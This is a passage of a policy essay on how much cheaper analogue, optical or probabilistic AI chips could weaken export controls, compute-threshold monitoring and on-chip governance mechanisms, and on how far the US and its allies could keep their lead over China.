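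BIS would have a fairly good case for controlling the resistor grid, which effectively performs multiply-accumulate operations. Bit length is harder to apply because a current doesn't have one. An official could use the precision of the digital numbers that enter the grid, but this would favour low-precision hardware. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second has a TPP of 8,000 at 8 bits and 4,000 at 4 bits. If developers learn to do the same AI work at 4 bits, the chip remains as useful but its TPP drops below the 4,800 threshold.

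A probabilistic chip might not perform any multiply-accumulate operations. Its TPP could then be zero even if it trained models very well. BIS's instruction to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises wouldn't help unless the manufacturer advertised the chip's speed in multiply-accumulate operations.

All of this is a reading of the text, and BIS might read it differently. BIS can also change the text quickly, because the law exempts export rules from the usual requirement to give notice and invite comments beforehand. Gaps in the definition would therefore probably cause temporary confusion rather than permanent failure, provided the new chips came from companies and factories the US can regulate.

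### Factories matter more than definitions

The controls work because China can't easily replace what the US refuses to sell. China has no access to ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment by printing layers in several passes, but this is slow and spoils more of the chips. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck, and the US controls it separately, under 3A090.c. Even Nvidia has to ration it. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* warns that making older chips for China could use up memory, logic and packaging capacity needed to make newer chips for the US and its allies.

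ARIA hopes to make the most advanced factories less necessary, and a chip that does its arithmetic in memory may also need less high-bandwidth memory. China has many factories that can make older kinds of chip. If one of them could produce a competitive AI processor, export controls on the chips themselves (3A090) would matter little, because China would not need to import them. The US could still restrict equipment and design software, but China already has much of what it needs to make older kinds of chip.

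Two chips with the same price and performance could have opposite effects on export controls, depending on where they can be made. If a cheap chip needs TSMC's best production line, the US keeps its leverage and may even gain some, because China would lose more by being denied the chip. If a 20-year-old factory can make it, the US largely loses that leverage.

### China's photonic chips

Export controls give Chinese researchers a reason to look for such a chip, and some are trying to compute with light. The channels that carry light across a chip are hundreds of nanometres wide, so a factory can make them without being able to print the smallest features.

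The best-known results come from Tsinghua University. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen et al., 2023) reports a chip called ACCEL that performs 4.6 quadrillion operations per second, with electronics made on a 180-nanometre process from the 1990s. If BIS counted these operations as 8-bit, ACCEL's TPP would be 36,800, more than twice the H100's.

In the experiments, ACCEL performed much narrower tasks, sorting photographs into three categories with 82% accuracy and pictures of clothing into ten with 85.5%. Light does over 99% of the counted operations as it passes through optics that apply a fixed transformation, so most of ACCEL's speed isn't available for other tasks. ACCEL is good evidence that an old factory can make very fast analogue hardware, but very weak evidence that such hardware can replace GPUs. It also shows that operation counts can be misleading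 when a chip isn't programmable.

Tsinghua's next chip, Taichi, was a more ambitious project. In experiments reported in 2024 by Xu and colleagues, it recognised 1,623 kinds of handwritten character with about 92% accuracy and generated music and pictures in set styles, though the paper's title, *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence*, suggests something close to a frontier model. The same group also trained optical networks on the optical hardware itself, which is closer to ARIA's original target. Those networks had millions of parameters, and frontier language models are at least tens of thousands of times larger.

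These experiments make the older-factory route more than hypothetical, but none of them trained or ran a large language model, so they don't show that China has escaped the controls. Export controls strengthen China's incentive to take that route, because a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has more reason to rewrite its software for an unfamiliar machine than an American company that can.

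### Keeping a relative lead

Defenders of export controls can reply that the aim is to stay ahead of China, not to hold it below some fixed amount of computing, and that the leader stays just as far ahead if everyone's hardware becomes a thousand times cheaper. US policy uses similar language. In January 2026, BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" when it moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200.

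*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs? (2026)* estimates that the policy changes then under discussion could shrink the performance gap the controls created from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. IFP instead compared the total computing power of the US and China, and estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the US advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on Chinese demand.

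The reply is right about one kind of success. Suppose the US spends three times as much as China on AI hardware, and the controls mean that each dollar buys the US five times as much computing. The US advantage is

3 × 5 = 15 times.

If chips become a thousand times cheaper for both the US and China and the controls still work, the US keeps its 15-fold advantage in compute. If only the US and its allies can get the new chips, the advantage grows to 15,000-fold, at least until China catches up. But if both countries can make the new chips in older factories, a dollar buys the same amount of compute in each. Export controls would then contribute nothing, and the US advantage would fall to the 3-fold that comes from its higher spending.

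The lead could shrink further if hardware became so cheap that something else, such as electricity or data centres, limited how much computing each country could use. A country short of either can't turn a larger chip budget into a proportionally larger lead.

A relative lead is also the wrong goal where a fixed amount of computing power is enough to cause harm. A rival with enough computing power to develop a cyberweapon can do so even if the US has 15 times as much. Export controls are even less suited to stopping small groups, because they mostly target countries.

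### British export rules

British companies that sell ARIA-funded chips abroad may need permission from two governments. Britain has its own list of controlled goods, which ministers expanded in April 2024. They added quantum computers, some chips that operate at very low temperatures and the technology for the newest type of transistor, but no equivalent of the TPP test. An older entry covers fast digital computers, but it measures speed on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the entry largely doesn't cover them.

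A less familiar entry, 4A004, may be more relevant. It covers "optical computers" and "neural computers" and sets no minimum speed. It defines an optical computer as one that represents data with light and has logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. Lumai's machine meets the first condition, but a processor that converts light back into electrical signals between steps may not meet the second. A neural computer must have hardware that can adjust its own connections in response to earlier data. An analogue chip for training fits that definition better than one that only runs a finished model. The US list has the same entry, so a chip not covered by 3A090 could still need an American licence under 4A004.

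The government can also require a licence for unlisted goods if it suspects they are for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in certain countries, including China.

US rules can also apply to British chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with US technology or equipment can need a US licence. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule keeps the provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. Practically every advanced factory uses American equipment, so a British start-up that has its chips made by TSMC would need US permission to sell them to China if they met the 3A090 definition. The start-up may also have to apply for approved-designer status, because without it TSMC must presume that a chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is controlled.

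Neither government has much control over published ideas. British controls cover designs and know-how sent abroad by email, but they exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. A company could need a licence to send its production files abroad, but a university group could publish the principle behind the same chip, and anyone could use it, including a Chinese factory.

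## Monitoring large clusters and building rules into chips

Training thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and export controls reveal little about where a chip goes after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of possible remedies, notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check reported training compute. Some researchers therefore want governments to watch the hardware directly, by monitoring large clusters or building rules into the chips. Cheaper hardware would make clusters harder to find, but it would also make chip-level rules more useful, provided the new chips had them.

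### A cap on training

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers human extinction a plausible result of building AI much smarter than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the US and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building such a system. Its main rules are:

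- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored data centre.
- Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they can't monitor must stop making AI chips.
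- Governments restrict research that would weaken the cap, including better training methods and the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips".

The research rule would apply to ARIA's programme if Britain joined. The coalition's technical body would decide whether to supervise or prohibit such work. Scher and colleagues include chip design partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to conceal.

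They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues more modestly that governments should avoid losing the option. Barnett co-wrote the draft treaty, so this isn't an independent assessment of it. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI development would take largely the same monitoring as halting it, so even people who reject the ban have reason to care whether governments can track the hardware.

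The 16-chip limit and the 10^24 cap are designed to work together. At 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore do small training runs but would take impractically long to reach the cap. The limit also exempts nearly all hobbyists, because very few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips.

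At a thousandth of the price, the same computing power would cost $500, and the limit would cover ordinary enthusiasts. The coalition could exempt them by raising the limit a thousandfold, but an unmonitored cluster could then complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 18 hours. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to create a similar problem by eventually making consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

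The draft also has a gap for chips from older factories. It treats AI chips as a subset of chips made on a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. On a literal reading, fast analogue chips made on a 180-nanometre process would not count, however many someone put together. The coalition could easily rewrite the definition, but finding and monitoring all the factories that could make such chips would take much longer.

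### What inspectors can see now

Ansari rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Most of the deployable ones observe computing from outside the chip. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although only where nobody was trying to disguise their computing. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal large sites, inspectors can visit them, and sales and customs records show where chips went.

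Each of these methods has limits even at today's prices. Billing records don't cover companies that own their machines. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. Detection also depends heavily on a data centre's size. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

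A worked example shows what cheaper hardware might do to the power signal. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. An H100 draws 700 watts, but assume 1.3 kilowatts to include its share of the server, networking and cooling. The run then uses

7,000,000 hours × 1.3 kW ≈ 9 million kWh,

or 9 gigawatt-hours. Over 90 days (2,160 hours), the average power is

9,000 MWh / 2,160 hours ≈ 4 megawatts.

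That is about 3,250 chips, which already falls between the cluster sizes that Scher and colleagues think are easy to find and those they are unsure about. If the hardware needed a thousandth of the energy, the same run would draw 4 kilowatts. That is less than a typical home charger for an electric car, so the run would not stand out in satellite images or to an electricity company.

This only happens if energy use falls along with price, which ARIA's cost target doesn't guarantee. If chips became a thousand times cheaper but used just as much power, the run would still need 4 megawatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $730,000, far more than the chips. Buyers would have a strong reason to prefer efficient designs, but manufacturers might not be able to supply a thousandfold improvement. Even a tenfold improvement would cut the run's power use to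 about 400 kilowatts, which would be hard to pick out among ordinary commercial buildings.

The biggest developers would probably keep using all the power they could get, so their sites would stay visible, but power use and heat would no longer help find everyone else. Billing records would also cover a smaller share of total compute as more developers bought their own machines. Inspections would still work, but inspectors need to know where to go, and the draft treaty allows at most 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites per country per year. That limit may be enough when a suspicious site is the size of a warehouse, but it would be too low if any office could be one.

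Production records would stay useful for longer, because a chip factory remains large and expensive to build even if its chips become cheap. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold. But a factory's records only show that a chip exists and who first bought it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Production records would also become less useful if many older factories could make competitive AI chips, because inspectors would have far more factories to monitor.

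### Rules built into chips

If outsiders can't see a cluster, the chips themselves might report on it. Ansari's survey covers four main ways of doing this.

| Mechanism | What the chip does | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Replies to a timed signal | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance requires research |
| Operation metering | Counts its own operations | Requires research |
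| Time-limited licence | Slows down or stops unless an authority renews its permission | Near-term using existing security features; resisting governments requires research |
| Flexible guarantee processor | Works under a second processor that certifies or restricts what it does | Requires research |

A **location check** relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

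300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Real networks add delays, so the result is usually precise enough to identify a country but not a building. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of under $1m over several years.

Location checks are also the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that legislators are negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill, whose final text is due this December. The Commerce Department could choose between location signals and other methods, such as periodic audits. The US chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to *Nvidia Privately Told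 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

**Operation metering** would give regulators a count of a chip's operations, which is what training thresholds are based on. The H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not for use against an uncooperative owner. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Each circuit would have up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

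The same circuits could enforce a **time-limited licence**. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down (to 1% of its normal speed in one version) until an authority issues a new one. This is more dependable than a remote off-switch because no stop signal has to reach the chip. The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one, since few countries would want a foreign government to decide whether their data centres keep running.

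The **flexible guarantee processor** combines these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read all data going in and out. ARIA commissioned the report, so the agency has supported work on governing AI chips as well as on making them cheaper.

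The second processor would issue signed receipts. If three chips contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to a model, their processors could add up the receipts and certify that the model took *X* + *Y* + *Z* operations, or only that the total was below some limit. A government could then check that a rival had kept to an agreement without learning how the rival's model works. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run at a cap. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

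Nobody has built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours the idea but describes it as conceptual. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect a secure one to take several years.

Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that metering and other enforcement built into hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to reach enough of the chips in use. If work started now, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If ARIA's devices reached the market in 2033, the new mechanisms would become common on ordinary chips just as a different kind of chip began to replace them. Scher and colleagues think adding security to existing chips could take only one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

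### From a few digital chips to many kinds

Of the four mechanisms, location checks and licences require the least from the chip and its maker. They need a small digital circuit that can hold a secret key and, for a licence, switch off something essential. An optical or analogue processor already needs digital circuits to get data in and out, so its maker could add this one.

Metering would be possible on some analogue chips. A grid of resistors with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications each time it runs, so a counter at its edge could record the number of runs and multiply by a million. A probabilistic chip may have no operations to count, so regulators might have to meter its running time or energy use instead and work out a separate conversion for each design.

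A guarantee processor could watch the data entering and leaving almost any chip, but checking what the chip did with that data could be harder. Some proposals have inspectors repeat part of a training run and compare the results. A chip that uses random noise won't give exactly the same result twice, even when its owner is honest, so inspectors would need to know how much variation to expect from each chip design.

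Security hardware could also become too expensive relative to the chip it protects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that security costing 5% or even 10% of the chip's price would be tolerable. For a $26,000 chip, 5% is $1,300. If the chip's price fell to $26, the same security hardware would cost 50 times as much as the chip. Manufacturers could reduce the cost per chip by sealing many chips in one enclosure. The problem wouldn't arise if the new hardware came as a $26,000 chip that was a thousand times faster.

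Having more suppliers would complicate governance more than any one unusual design would. A rule that bound Nvidia would cover most of today's market. For an international system, Aarne and Petrie want registers of chip factories and their equipment, permanent observers where the security components are made, and detailed testing of randomly chosen devices. That seems manageable for a handful of factories and designers. With dozens of each, it would cost far more, and a single country that allowed production without the security features could supply everyone who wanted to avoid them.

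### Should the supply chain stay concentrated?

Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it, whereas ARIA wants to diversify supply. Ansari's timetable sharpens the conflict, because on-chip mechanisms will take years to develop and governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all the chips.

The conflict is less severe for some kinds of diversification. At minimum, Barnett wants chipmaking equipment to go only to places likely to cooperate with future monitoring. A new factory in Britain would meet that condition, though it would give inspectors one more site to cover. The draft treaty would allow even a Chinese factory if China had joined and let inspectors in, whereas US export controls aim to prevent any competitive Chinese factory. The treaty is incompatible with chips that factories outside the monitoring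 system can make.

Barnett thinks a new manufacturing method that removes the need for huge factories is unlikely in the near term, because such methods have historically taken decades to mature. This is reasonable, but it only partly addresses the concern about ARIA's programme. A resistor grid or optical chip that worked well enough when made on an old production line would need a new design and software but no new manufacturing method, so it could arrive sooner. The evidence so far, from chips that do narrow tasks, doesn't show that such a design is close.

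ARIA also aims to widen access to AI, which fits better with monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large data centres. Cheap chips could lower rental prices without spreading the hardware among more owners. But they would also make ownership affordable, and many people would prefer it for privacy or independence.

### Distributed training and the moving frontier

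A limit on cluster size is based on the assumption that serious training has to happen in one place. Distributed training, in which separate sites train the same model over a network, weakens that assumption. Ansari cites research showing that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is powerful by the standards of its time.

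Cheaper hardware would add to this pressure because more groups could afford several small sites. Barnett's possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the size at which monitoring starts. A lower threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive, and cheap hardware would already have brought many ordinary users under monitoring at the existing threshold.

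Aarne and Petrie have a more reassuring reply to the worry that powerful AI will need less and less compute. They were writing about better algorithms, but their reasoning also applies to cheaper chips. Like Heim and Pilz, they expect the developers with the most compute to stay ahead. Those developers could then use their more capable models to build defences against weaker ones. On this view, governments only need to govern the frontier as it moves.

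This doesn't help if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the same problem Heim and Pilz raised about biological weapons. The leaders' defences might not be ready before such a capability spreads.

The reply helps supporters of the draft treaty even less. It depends on the leaders continuing to advance, which a fixed cap on training is meant to prevent. While the cap held, cheaper chips would let more and more developers catch up with the leaders, who couldn't train larger models to stay ahead.
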